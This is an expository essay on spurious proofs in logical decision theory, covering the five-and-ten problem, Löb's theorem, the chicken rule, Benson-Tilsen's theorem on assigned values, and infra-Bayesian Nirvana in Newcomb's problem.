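In the first row, the oracle immediately confirms that the 10 pays 10, and Agent takes it. Agent values the 5 at 0, which is spurious but harmless. The nine-line derivation covers the second row. In the fourth row, suppose there is a proof that Agent takes the 5. Then there is a proof that the 10 pays 0, so Agent values the 10 at 0. It values the 5 at either 0 or 5, and takes it in both cases because the 5 wins ties. By Löb's theorem, Agent takes the 5. In the third row, the 10 wins ties, and the same reasoning with the notes swapped shows that Agent takes the 10.

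The last two agents differ only in their tie-breaking rule. A programmer might add such a rule without much thought, for options that really are worth the same. Here it determines whether Agent gets 5 dollars or 10.

### Proofs planted by another program

Even if an agent's own search order is harmless, the agent could still accept a proof from somewhere else. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (posting as cousin_it, 2012) describes an agent that receives a proof and checks it. If the proof validly shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it decides in its own way. An action counts as best if the agent gets some sum u by taking it and at most u by not taking it.

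The proof comes from a program called Q, which looks for a proof of one particular sentence:

*If Agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if Agent does not take the 5, it gets at most 5.*

Call this sentence X. Q goes through all proofs in order until it finds one of X, then gives it to Agent. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, Agent confirms that it is valid, and Agent takes the 5. Both halves of X are then true. The second half looks false, since the other note is worth 10, but it is true because Agent takes the 5 instead. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore finds a proof, and Agent takes the 5.

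Q ignores every proof that the 10 is better and stops only when it finds a proof of X, so if X is provable, Q will find a proof regardless of the order in which it searches. In the comments, Nesov calls this "motivated skepticism" and remarks that if an agent takes such a program's output seriously, the program's proofs can lead it to do anything at all. The agent can't protect itself by checking the proof, because the proof is valid.

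Slepnev also shows how a programmer could produce the same failure by accident. Suppose Universe runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. The natural proof that the 10 is better has to include that calculation, which makes it longer, but the spurious proof for the 5 doesn't, so its length stays about the same. An agent that starts with whichever actions seem likely to have short proofs may then find the spurious proof first. If the calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent may take the 5, which is the correct choice, but for a spurious reason.

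One commenter asked whether anyone could design a universe that fools an agent that searches for proofs itself, starting with the shortest. Slepnev did not know. Another commenter tried putting a proof search inside Universe, so that the payoffs would depend on its result. Slepnev objected that PA could not easily verify "if X is provable, then X", because the agent might find some other proof earlier. A later version avoided this problem, but no agent could get more than 5 in that universe, so taking the 5 was no longer a mistake. The discussion ended without an agreed example.

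### Could the agent really prove the key step?

Many readers suspect that the Löbian argument relies on an illegitimate step, and *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* explains this suspicion in detail. The argument works only if PA can prove that Agent takes the 5 if the misleading claims are provable. An agent that stops at the first useful proof will then take the 5 only if it hasn't already found a proof that favours the 10. The post argues that to rule out such an earlier proof, the agent would have to prove that no provable sentence has a shorter disproof, which it cannot do. PA can prove the key step for an agent that looks only for proofs of the misleading claims, but that result is not very interesting, because the programmer has guaranteed that the agent will either take the 5 or run forever.

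The objection is right about an agent whose search order PA cannot analyse, and Benson-Tilsen says much the same about lines 3 and 7. But it doesn't apply to the oracle agent, which considers the correct payoffs along with the incorrect ones and still takes the 5 in the second row of the table. The derivation of this result requires only that Agent asks about 0 before 10, which anyone can read in its code. It does not require a proof that PA is consistent.

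Another design, which seems cautious, takes the 10 by default and takes the 5 only if it finds a proof that the 5 pays more. It still takes the 5 if it searches for long enough, because finding a proof that favours the 10 doesn't stop the search, which continues until it finds the spurious proof that the 5 pays more.

A reply to the post argues that the breakdown is not inevitable, and that the example is a test for decision procedures, which we often have to alter before we can run the test. That reading seems right. The derivation shows that valid reasoning from true premises cannot guarantee the 10, but it does not show that every agent that reasons about itself will take the 5.

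A little uncertainty might break the loop. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), one commenter proposes an agent that chooses a probability of taking the 10, never exactly 0 or 1, and looks for a proof of how its payoff depends on that probability. If it proved that the 10 pays 0, it would still take the 10 with some tiny probability ε and would expect an average payoff of 5 − 5ε. Its real average would be 5 + 5ε, so acting on the claim would no longer make it true.

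Garrabrant responds by giving the agent a twin with the same code and paying both nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that they choose alike, so taking the 10 is better. But if it can also prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the 5, then taking the 10 pays 0. Garrabrant assumes that an agent with two conflicting proofs takes the 5 by default, so the twin does take the 5. The commenter answers that the twin has its own tiny chance of doing something else, so neither proof would work. Even if that is correct, the agent avoids this mistake only because its programmer added the uncertainty everywhere the code runs.

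### Agents with a limit on proof length

Real programs have to stop searching at some point. Slepnev's 2010 agent examines all proofs up to a fixed length, and only then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. This protects it from the nine-line argument. A proof that taking the 10 yields 0 does no harm as long as the proof that it yields 10 is also within the limit, because the agent uses the higher figure. A proof that taking the 5 yields a million would make the agent take the 5 and get only 5, so PA would have proved something false, which is impossible if PA is sound.

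The protection can fail if the limit is too low, because the agent may miss the natural proof for the 10 and find only a spurious one. Slepnev later called the limit a "magic constant", because the programmer cannot work out its value from the code that describes the universe.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that Löb's theorem can apply even to limited searches, although the original theorem guarantees only that a proof exists, and that proof might be too long to find. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length, measured in characters.

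*If PA proves that, for every k, p(k) is true whenever it has a proof within the limit f(k), then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.*

The limit on proof length has to grow quickly enough as k increases. Critch expects that in practical proof systems it need only grow faster than the logarithm of k. A single general proof covers all large values of k, and applying it to one of them mainly means writing that value down. The number of digits this takes grows with the logarithm of k, so even a million needs only seven. The self-referential proof therefore grows more slowly than the limit and eventually fits inside it.

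We can apply this to an agent that takes the 10 unless it finds a proof of at most k characters that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 0. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and both claims are true. PA can verify this for every k, so Critch's theorem applies with k as the limit. For k above some threshold, PA proves the two claims, and the agent takes the 5. If k is too small for the agent to complete any proof, it takes the 10 by default and gets 5 dollars more than it would with a large k.

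The same effect can help agents. Critch considers a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A program called FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, within k characters, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each program seems to need the other to cooperate first. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists got the answer wrong at first or gave an invalid argument for it. For large k the two programs cooperate, because the proof that they will is self-fulfilling.

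Agents with limited searches can avoid spurious proofs by using the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. Suppose the natural proofs in a problem have at most L characters. If there were also a spurious proof that short, its conclusion about an action would conflict with that of a natural proof. The agent could combine the two into a proof, only slightly longer than 2L characters, that it won't take that action. Nesov therefore has the agent apply the rule to all proofs up to that length before it decides. A spurious proof of at most L characters would then lead the agent to take an action that it had proved in PA it wouldn't take. If PA is sound, this can't happen, so no such spurious proof exists and the agent finds the natural proofs first.

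The programmer must know L in advance, and a commenter notes that changing the length of the check also changes the agent, which could change L. *A model of UDT without proof limits* has the agent measure L for itself. The agent finds a claim about each action, records the lengths of the proofs, and then spends 10^L steps checking for proofs that it will not take some action. This works unless the natural proofs are exponentially longer than the spurious ones. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct such a case, but had not found one.

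These defences also depend on the agent searching thoroughly. Garrabrant warns that a less orderly theorem-prover might never prove "I take the 5", which would trigger the rule, but might prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" and use that to complete the Löbian argument.

Some readers of Slepnev's posts suggested using proof length to tell spurious claims from genuine ones. For example, we might reject "if A, then B" when the quickest way to prove it is to disprove A. Slepnev replied that he could defeat such a test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a case that doesn't require altering the formal system. In its universe, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10,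 and otherwise takes action 2.

Since PA is consistent, action 1 seems to pay 10. But PA can prove that if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 0. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Then PA proves that action 1 pays 10. PA also proves that the agent takes action 1, because it can verify the proof that the agent acted on. So PA proves that the payoff is 10, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the payoff is 0.

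PA thus proves that action 1 yields 0, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The proof is fairly short and does not first show that the agent rejects action 1. PA cannot prove that the agent rejects action 1, because it could then also prove that action 1 yields 10, and the agent would take it.

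## Valuing an impossible action as the best or the worst outcome

An agent that turns down the 10 does so because it has proved that it won't take the 10 and then gives the 10 a low value. That value is whichever payoff the agent's search happened to reach first, but a programmer could choose it deliberately. Choosing the best possible value protects the agent from turning down the 10, though it seems perverse for the agent to want most what it is certain not to do. The worst possible value seems more natural, since it amounts to crossing impossible actions off the list, but it doesn't provide this protection.

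### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov arrived at the chicken rule in April 2011, in the form "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The name compares it to the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev makes it the first step of an agent that can ask an oracle what PA proves:

1. If PA proves that Agent does not take some action, take that action.
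2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff such that PA proves "if Agent takes this action, it gets this payoff". If some action has no such payoff, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found in step 2.

Slepnev tests the agent on Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent's code, and uses two lemmas to show that the agent takes one box.

*Lemma 1. PA proves that taking one box pays 1,000,000 and that taking both pays 1,000.*

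As before, this follows from Universe's code alone, without looking inside Agent.

*Lemma 2. PA proves no other payoff for either action.*

Suppose PA also proved that taking one box pays 42. Agent cannot get both 42 and 1,000,000, so PA could prove that Agent does not take one box. Agent would find this theorem in step 1 and take one box, which would make the theorem false. PA is sound, so it has no false theorems and does not prove that taking one box pays 42. The same argument works for every other wrong payoff.

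Agent therefore compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and takes one box. Step 1 never makes Agent act, because PA never proves that Agent rejects an action. The step matters only because including it in the code prevents such proofs, which spurious counterfactuals depend on.

Slepnev first wrote that a theorem that triggered step 1 would make PA inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a commenter objected. The right word depends on the order in which step 1 checks the actions. If the theorem is about the first action Agent checks, PA can prove that Agent finds the theorem and takes the action, so PA is inconsistent. If it is about a later action, PA would also have to prove that it has no such theorem about the earlier actions. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which PA can't do if it is consistent. In that case the theorem would be false without making PA inconsistent.

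PA can't prove Lemma 2 either, because a theory that proves some statement is unprovable in it also proves its own consistency, which PA can't do. Agent therefore chooses correctly for a reason it can't prove in its own theory.

An agent that takes an action as soon as it finds the action impossible behaves as if it valued impossible actions above everything else. We could delete step 1 and have Agent record an infinite payoff for any action that PA proves it does not take, and step 3 would then choose that action. In this sense, the chicken rule assigns impossible actions the highest value.

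One commenter proposed the opposite choice, which gives impossible actions the lowest value. Agent would drop step 1 and take the best action that PA does not rule out. Nesov replied that this is a kind of fatalism, because the agent asks what the laws of nature imply it will do instead of what it should do. Such an agent also needs a default action in case PA rules out every action. Suppose PA proves that Agent takes the default. Then PA rules out all the other actions, which leaves either the default or nothing, and Agent takes the default in both cases. So if PA proves that Agent takes the default, Agent takes it. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that Agent takes the default, whatever the payoffs are.

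### Searching from the best outcome down

An agent can follow the chicken rule without having it written into its code. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that ranks possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it asks the oracle, for each action in turn, whether PA proves that the action leads to that outcome. It takes the first action for which the answer is yes. If there is none, it moves on to the next outcome. If it gets no yes for any outcome, it takes the first of its actions.

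In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program, with the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent first asks the oracle whether cooperating leads to 3 and whether defecting does. Neither does, because both programs do the same thing, so the oracle answers no both times. The agent then asks whether cooperating leads to 2. PA proves that it does, so the agent cooperates.

This only works if PA has no spurious proof that defecting leads to 3. Suppose PA proved that the agent rejects some action. By explosion, PA would then prove that this action leads to the best outcome on the list, so the agent would stop searching at that outcome. It would take either the action PA proved it rejects, which is impossible if PA is sound, or another action that also provably leads to the best outcome, in which case it really does get that outcome. Here nobody can get 3, so PA rules out neither action,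 and the only proofs the agent finds describe real consequences.

A few spurious proofs can remain, but they do no harm. Slepnev's *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* presents a similar agent in provability logic, a logic for reasoning about what PA proves, and Fallenstein gives an example in the comments. Suppose the agent asks about the 10 dollar note before the 5. It first asks whether taking the 10 leads to a payoff of 10. The answer is yes, so it takes the 10. PA can prove this, so it also proves that the agent does not take the 5, and hence that taking the 5 would have paid 10. But the agent has already made the right choice. Fallenstein concludes that such an agent either gets the highest possible outcome or finds no spurious counterfactuals.

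Slepnev remarked in the same discussion that the new agent no longer had the chicken rule, and could not remember why the old one needed it. The old agent kept only one payoff for each action, and without step 1 that payoff could be a spurious low one. The new agent collects every provable payoff and acts on the best. If it could prove that it rejects an action, it could also prove that the action yields the best payoff of all, so it would want to take that action. One commenter therefore said the new design contained an implicit chicken rule.

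### Benson-Tilsen's theorem

These arguments show that the highest value works, but not whether a more moderate value would work as well. Benson-Tilsen settles this for a class of simple agents, with a theorem for predicting what an agent will do from its true payoffs and its assigned values.

The model has a finite number of actions, and the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes. For each action, PA proves "if Agent takes this action, it gets u", where u is the true payoff. As before, Agent uses an oracle to find the first provable payoff on each action's list. It then takes the action for which it found the highest payoff, and if there is a tie, it takes the highest-numbered action among those tied.

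Under these assumptions, Agent could avoid spurious proofs by asking what other programs would get in its place, such as one that always takes the 10. Benson-Tilsen doesn't allow this because the model is meant to help us understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves. If an agent facing its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma replaces itself with a program that always cooperates, it learns how the copy treats a different program, but not what happens when the agent and the copy both cooperate.

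Apart from the true payoff, only the first payoff on each list can affect Agent's choice. If Agent keeps some payoff for an action before it reaches the true one, then PA has proved two different payoffs for that action, so PA can prove that Agent does not take it. By explosion, PA can then prove every payoff for that action, including the first on the list, so Agent keeps that one. Agent therefore keeps the true payoff of any action that PA doesn't rule out. For an action that PA does rule out, Agent keeps the first payoff on the list, which is therefore the action's assigned value.

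We say one number *beats* another if it is higher, or if the two are equal and the tie-breaking rule favours the first number's action.

- Action K *dominates* action J if K's true payoff and K's assigned value both beat J's assigned value.
- Action K is *safe* if K dominates every action whose true payoff beats K's, and no action with a true payoff that K's beats dominates K.

*Theorem. Exactly one action is safe, and Agent takes it.*

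To prove this, suppose Agent takes K. Because PA is sound, it doesn't prove that Agent rejects K, so Agent has kept K's true payoff.

Suppose Agent takes K, and let J be a better action. If Agent had kept J's true payoff, it would not have taken K. So it kept J's assigned value, and K's true payoff beats that value. For K to dominate J, K's assigned value must also beat J's. If it did not, J's assigned value would beat K's, and PA could prove that if "Agent does not take K" is provable, then Agent keeps the assigned values of both actions and therefore does not take K. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove that Agent does not take K, which is false. So K dominates J.

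Now let J be a worse action than K, and suppose that J dominates K. As before, assume within PA that "Agent does not take K" is provable. Then Agent keeps K's assigned value. For J, it keeps either the true payoff or the assigned value, and both are higher than K's assigned value, so Agent does not take K. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves that Agent does not take K, which is false. So J does not dominate K.

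This shows that the action Agent takes is safe. It is also the only safe action. If two actions were safe, the worse one would have to dominate the better one, and the better one would then fail the second half of the definition.

The theorem lets us predict Agent's choice without looking for proofs. We compare two actions at a time, and the better one wins unless the worse one dominates it. Benson-Tilsen shows that these comparisons never form a cycle, so a single pass through the actions finds the winner. In the nine-line argument, for example, the 5 had a true payoff and an assigned value of 5, both higher than the 0 assigned to the 10, so the 5 dominated the 10 and Agent took the 5.

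### Why only the highest value is sure to work

A programmer who already knows the true payoffs can assign values that lead to the right action, but doesn't need an agent. Benson-Tilsen states in a corollary that a programmer who knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs can guarantee that Agent takes the best action only by making every assigned value at least as high as every possible payoff.

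Let J be the action with the lowest assigned value, and suppose some possible payoff is higher than that value. For all the programmer knows, another action K has that payoff. Then K's true payoff and K's assigned value are both higher than J's assigned value, so K dominates J. Agent therefore won't take J, even if J's true payoff is far higher than K's.

When an agent assigns impossible actions a value higher than every possible payoff, no action dominates any other, and the safe action is the best one.

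The proof of the corollary assumes that J could pay more than K, so the corollary can fail when there are very few possible payoffs. If the only possible payoffs are 5 and 10, Agent can assign 10 to one note and 5 to the other and still always choose correctly, provided it breaks ties in favor of the note assigned 5. This exception matters little in practice, because it works only when the programmer sets the values at the very top of the scale anyway.

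The table gives four cases in which every action has the same assigned value.

| True payoffs | Assigned value | Ties go to the action that pays | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 50 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100, 50 and 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 10 and 5 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 and 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

In the top row, suppose it is provable in PA that Agent takes the action that pays 1. Then PA rules out the other two actions, and Agent values each of them at 0. Agent values the remaining action at 1, or at 0 if PA rules that one out as well. It takes that action in both cases, because it breaks ties in that action's favor. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that Agent takes the action that pays 1. The argument doesn't depend on the 100 or the 50, so Agent would make the same choice if the other actions paid a million.

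The same reasoning does not prove that Agent takes the 100. Suppose PA proves that Agent takes the 100. Agent then values the other two actions at 0, and it should value the 100 correctly. But PA can't rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so Agent would value all three actions at 0 and the tie would go to the action that pays 1. PA therefore can't prove that if it proves Agent takes the 100, then Agent takes the 100, and Löb's theorem does not apply. The tie-breaking rule affects this agent so much because it determines what happens in a case that PA can't rule out.

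The argument for the worst action fails in the row with an assigned value of 1,000. Suppose it is provable that Agent takes the action that pays 1. Agent then values the other two at 1,000 and, unless PA is inconsistent, takes one of them. PA can't rule out any of the three actions. If it did, Agent would value that action at 1,000 and take either it or another action PA had ruled out, so PA would have proved something false. Agent therefore values all three actions correctly and takes the one that pays 100.

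If Agent assigns a value of 7 to actions it believes impossible, it takes the higher payoff when the payoffs are 10 and 5, but the lower one when they are 10 and 8. In the first case, if Agent took the 5, it would have to value the 5 at 5, because a sound theory can't rule out the action Agent takes. But it values the 10 at either 10 or 7, both higher than 5, so it takes the 10. In the second case, suppose it is provable that Agent takes the 8. Agent then values the 10 at 7 and the 8 at either 8 or 7, and it takes the 8 even if the values tie. By Löb's theorem, it does take the 8.

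All four rows follow from a general rule. When all actions are assigned the same value, an action whose payoff is at least that value dominates those below it in the tie-breaking order, and an action with a lower payoff dominates nothing. So among the actions whose payoffs are at least the assigned value, Agent takes the one that the tie-breaking rule favours most. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest payoff. The assigned value works like a standard for what is good enough, so to guarantee the best action, the programmer has to set a value that no payoff can exceed.

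### Following the rule without an oracle

No real program has an oracle, but a program can carry out steps 1 and 2 together. It considers the actions one at a time and, for each one, checks all proofs in order of length. If it finds a proof that it does not take the current action, it takes that action at once. If it finds a proof of a payoff for the action, it records the payoff, finishes checking proofs of that length, and moves on to the next action. After considering every action, it takes the one with the highest recorded payoff.

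Suppose the shortest proof of a payoff for some action has length n. If PA had a proof of length n or less that the program rejects this action, the program would find that proof and take the action. The run up to that point is finite, so PA could trace it and prove that the program takes the action, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, any proof that the program rejects an action is longer than the proof that gave the action its value. This argument needs only consistency, but the oracle agent needed soundness for all but the first action it checks, because PA can't verify every answer the oracle gives.

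The program can't reach a spurious payoff by proving that it rejects the action and then using explosion, because the proof of rejection alone would be too long. But PA might have a short proof of the spurious payoff by some other route. The program could search for slightly longer proofs that it rejects the action, say up to n + 100, but no fixed margin covers every case. For example, a spurious proof might have 1,000 characters and the natural proof 5,000. Combining them gives a proof of a little over 6,000 characters that the program rejects the action, and a program that stops at 1,100 may never find it. Nesov's version checks all proofs up to slightly more than twice the length of the natural ones, so it would search past 10,000 characters and find the combined proof.

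### What the agent gives up

Benson-Tilsen does not consider the chicken rule wholly satisfactory, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its self-knowledge. An agent with the explicit rule can't prove that it will take the 10. If it could, it could also prove that it does not take the 5, and the rule would then make it take the 5.

Nesov pointed out in 2012 that the agent needs to give up only its unconditional predictions. It can still prove the conditional ones it needs for choosing, such as "if I cooperate, my copy cooperates". Other reasoners can still make unconditional predictions about the agent if their theory is stronger than PA. Standard set theory proves that PA is sound, so anyone who uses it can prove that Slepnev's agent takes one box. An agent that searches from the best outcome down may not lose even its unconditional predictions. Fallenstein's example agent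 checked the 10 first, so PA could prove that it would take the 10.

The rule can also cause problems between agents. Suppose two of Slepnev's agents play a prisoner's dilemma and differ only in the order of step 1. DefectFirst first checks whether PA proves that it does not defect, and CooperateFirst first checks whether PA proves that it does not cooperate. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and each agent would take the action it checks first. DefectFirst would get 3 for defecting, and CooperateFirst would get 0 for cooperating. PA can't rule out this case, so these are the only payoffs it could prove for those two actions. CooperateFirst therefore never has a reason to cooperate, so DefectFirst can't actually get 3 by defecting. If PA proved that defecting gets 3, DefectFirst would defect and the proof would turn out to be wrong. PA therefore proves no payoff for defecting,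 and DefectFirst gives up at step 2. Two agents that check the actions in the same order would have cooperated. Troll Bridge, a problem about whether to cross a dangerous bridge, relies on the same inability to rule out inconsistency.

The chicken rule is harder to apply to agents that use probabilities. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats exploration, in which the agent takes every action with some small probability, as the rule's counterpart. Both keep actions from becoming impossible, but an exploring agent sometimes takes bad actions, while an agent with the chicken rule never has to carry out its threat. A closer counterpart would be to immediately take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, this might only raise the probability from zero to an infinitesimal,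 a quantity smaller than every ordinary positive number.

### Would the agent keep the rule?

Benson-Tilsen also asks whether an agent that could edit its own code would delete the chicken rule. The theorem shows that the agent's choices can get much worse without the rule, even though the rule never makes the agent do anything. This is because the choices depend on what PA can prove about the agent's code.

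But the agent may be unable to see this. Suppose it has to choose between two successors for the five-and-ten problem, one with the explicit chicken rule and one that assigns low values to impossible actions. PA may prove, by Löb's theorem, that the successor without the rule takes the 5. PA has no proof that the successor with the rule takes the 10, because the rule is designed to prevent such proofs. An agent that acts only on payoffs it can prove would then know that deleting the rule yields 5, but wouldn't know what keeping it yields.

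An agent that reasons in a stronger theory than its successor does not have this problem. It can prove that PA is sound, and therefore that a successor that searches for proofs in PA and follows the chicken rule will take the 10. But this solution requires a weaker theory at each step, so a chain of successors can't all use the same theory. A successor that searches from the best outcome down also avoids the problem in the easy case where it considers the 10 first, because PA can then prove what it does.

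### Contradictions by another route

In *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, Chris Leong argues that an agent can run into a contradiction without proving anything about its own action. Leong imagines an agent that pictures only one number, the one it is about to choose, just before it chooses. The agent takes the 5. From detailed scans of its brain, someone could probably prove that it pictures a 5 without first proving that it takes the 5. The scans would also show that if it took the 10, it would picture a 10 beforehand. So if it took the 10, it would picture both a 5 and a 10, which contradicts its picturing only one number. Anything follows from a contradiction, including any payoff for taking the 10. The chicken rule seems to miss this contradiction because the rule applies to proofs about the action, and these proofs are about the mental picture that accompanies it.

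Leong gives a second version with a perfect predictor. If we can prove from the scans and how the predictor works that it predicts a 5, then supposing that the agent takes the 10 implies that the predictor predicts both 5 and 10.

The objection fails against an agent with an oracle. If PA proves that the agent pictures only a 5, and that it would picture a 10 if it took the 10, then PA also proves that the agent does not take the 10. The order of the proofs doesn't matter, because the oracle reports everything that is provable. The agent would find the theorem in step 1 and take the 10. So if PA is sound, the rule prevents it from proving that the agent takes the 5, that the agent pictures only a 5, or anything else that would reveal the action.

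An agent with a limited search is more exposed to spurious payoffs, because it might prove the payoff before it proves that it rejects the action. In Leong's cases, a small margin in proof length should be enough. Once a proof has derived a contradiction from "the agent takes the 10", it takes only another line or so to conclude that the agent does not take the 10, about as much as to conclude that the 10 pays nothing. Nesov's longer check also covers less direct routes, because it catches every spurious payoff that has a short enough proof.

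Leong's more general complaint is that the chicken rule is "a hack". It blocks one kind of contradiction but leaves open how to construct the situation in which an agent that takes the 5 takes the 10 instead. This seems right, since the rule ensures that an agent never has to reason from a supposition it has refuted, and therefore does not specify what would follow from one.

### Judging another program

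An agent can protect its reasoning about its own actions by threatening to take any action it rules out, but it can't make that threat on behalf of another program. Soares and Fallenstein show what happens when someone uses the search from best to worst to find the best action available to a program that always outputs Low. Outputs of High, Med and Low would give payoffs of 3, 2 and 1.

The search starts with the payoff of 3. If it tries Med before High, it checks whether PA proves "if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3". PA does prove this, because it proves that the program does not output Med, so the search selects Med as the best action. If the search tried High first, it would correctly select High, but only by luck, because PA proves that High leads to 3 for the same bad reason and would do so even if High led to 1.

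When the agent evaluates itself, it takes whichever action it selects as best. If it selected an action that PA proves it doesn't take, it would take that action and make PA's theorem false. The program that always outputs Low still outputs Low whatever the search selects, so no theorem of PA becomes false. Assigning impossible actions the highest value therefore gives correct results only when the agent's choice determines the action.

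The lowest value does no better here. It would give both High and Med a payoff of 1, so Low would look as good as either of them. To see that the program should have output High, we need the payoffs that High and Med would really have brought, which are 3 and 2. Soares and Fallenstein find this failure troubling, and doubt that deducing what follows from "the program outputs Med" is the right way to work out what would have happened if it had output Med.

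## Valuing a failed prediction as infinitely good

An agent with the chicken rule gives the highest value to an action it has proved it won't take. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel give the highest value to a different impossible situation, in which a perfect predictor of the agent's action gets it wrong. Their idea is part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent should learn and choose when it can't fully describe its world. Kosoy counts any world with such a predictor as one the agent can't fully describe, since an agent can't exactly model something that is modelling it.

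### Choosing by the worst case

An ordinary Bayesian agent has a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns a probability to everything that could happen. The usual proofs that such an agent will learn to predict well assume that the true hypothesis is on its list. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy objects that the agent can only use hypotheses simple enough for it to compute, so it starts out wrongly certain that the world is that simple.

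An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave things out. For an endless sequence of bits, one hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, with no claim about the others. The agent represents this by the set of all probability distributions in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0, and it doesn't try to say which member of the set is more likely. To evaluate a policy, which is a plan that fixes an action for every situation, it works out the policy's expected utility in each environment the hypothesis allows and keeps the lowest figure:

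value(policy) = the minimum, over all environments e in the set, of EU(policy in e)

The agent then follows the policy with the highest value. If the true environment is in the set, the agent can expect at least that value.

The agent's pessimism is limited because it weights its many hypotheses by ordinary probabilities and assumes the worst only within each one. A hypothesis in which a meteor kills the agent whatever it does makes all policies equally bad, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

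### One environment for each prediction

A predictor responds to the agent's policy, but the environments in this theory can respond directly only to its actions. Kosoy and Appel therefore write a separate environment for each policy the predictor might expect, with that prediction built in. Newcomb's problem needs two environments. In one, the predictor expected the agent to take one box, so the opaque box holds $1,000,000. In the other, it expected the agent to take both, so the opaque box is empty.

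This leaves two combinations that can't occur if the predictor is perfect, but the agent needs to assign them a value. Kosoy and Appel add a rule that sends the agent to Nirvana, an imaginary state of infinite reward, if it acts against the built-in prediction.

| | Environment that predicts one box | Environment that predicts both boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | ∞ | 1,000,000 |
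| Agent takes both boxes | ∞ | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An infinite value is never the lowest in its row, so the worst case for each choice is always a correct prediction. The agent compares 1,000,000 for taking one box with 1,000 for taking both, and takes one box.

Kosoy points out that the agent will never see anything that contradicts its seemingly absurd belief in Nirvana, because a perfect predictor makes no mistakes. The agent also won't pursue the reward, as long as each policy has an environment that predicts it correctly.

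The rule breaks down if the agent can decide by tossing a coin. It would have an even chance of contradicting either prediction, so both environments would be worth infinity, and the agent would consider the coin toss its best policy. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow only deterministic policies. An agent that wants to randomize has to use a device that counts as part of the environment, and a predictor may be able to foresee the device's output.

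Suppose we fill the two impossible cells with the money that would be in the boxes. Taking one box then yields 1,000,000 or 0, and taking both yields 1,001,000 or 1,000. The worst case is 0 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes both and gets 1,000. It does this to avoid taking one box and finding it empty, which can't happen.

Valuing failed predictions at minus infinity doesn't help, because both policies then have the same worst case and the agent's choice depends on its tie-breaking rule. A large finite penalty can produce a near tie. If we subtract a billion from the ordinary payoff whenever the prediction fails, the worst cases are −1,000,000,000 for taking one box and −998,999,000 for taking both, so the agent takes both boxes because of a difference between two outcomes that never occur.

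### Minimum or maximum

If an agent instead judged each policy by its best case, infinite reward for failed predictions would make every policy look infinitely good. A reward of minus infinity would give the right answer.

| Value of a failed prediction | Worst cases (one box, both boxes) | Choice by worst case | Best cases (one box, both boxes) | Choice by best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1,000,000 and 1,000 | one box | ∞ and ∞ | tie |
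| the money in the boxes | 0 and 1,000 | both boxes | 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 | both boxes |
| −∞ | −∞ and −∞ | tie | 1,000,000 and 1,000 | one box |

The right value for an impossible branch therefore depends on whether the agent takes the minimum or the maximum over branches. Infinity is the only value that never changes a minimum when added to a list, and minus infinity is the only one that never changes a maximum. Kosoy and Appel prefer the minimum because the agent is guaranteed to get at least that much, whereas an agent that expects the best case may get far less than it expects.

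Kosoy first introduced Nirvana as an ad hoc device and later found a more natural way to express it. An impossible event can be represented by an empty set of probability distributions, since there is no way for it to happen. By mathematical convention the minimum of an empty set is infinity, so the infinite reward follows from the definition of value. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* does something similar with losses between 0 and 1. When the agent contradicts a prediction, the probability of that branch disappears, so the branch adds zero loss, which is the best score on that scale.

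The chicken rule is an apparent exception to this pattern. It gives impossible actions the highest value in a maximum to make the agent willing to take them, not to keep them out of the comparison. An infra-Bayesian agent also becomes willing to take them if its set of environments is too small. For example, if the set contained only the environment where the prediction is both boxes, taking one box would be worth infinity, so the agent would take it. So for every policy, the set needs at least one environment where that policy doesn't lead to Nirvana.

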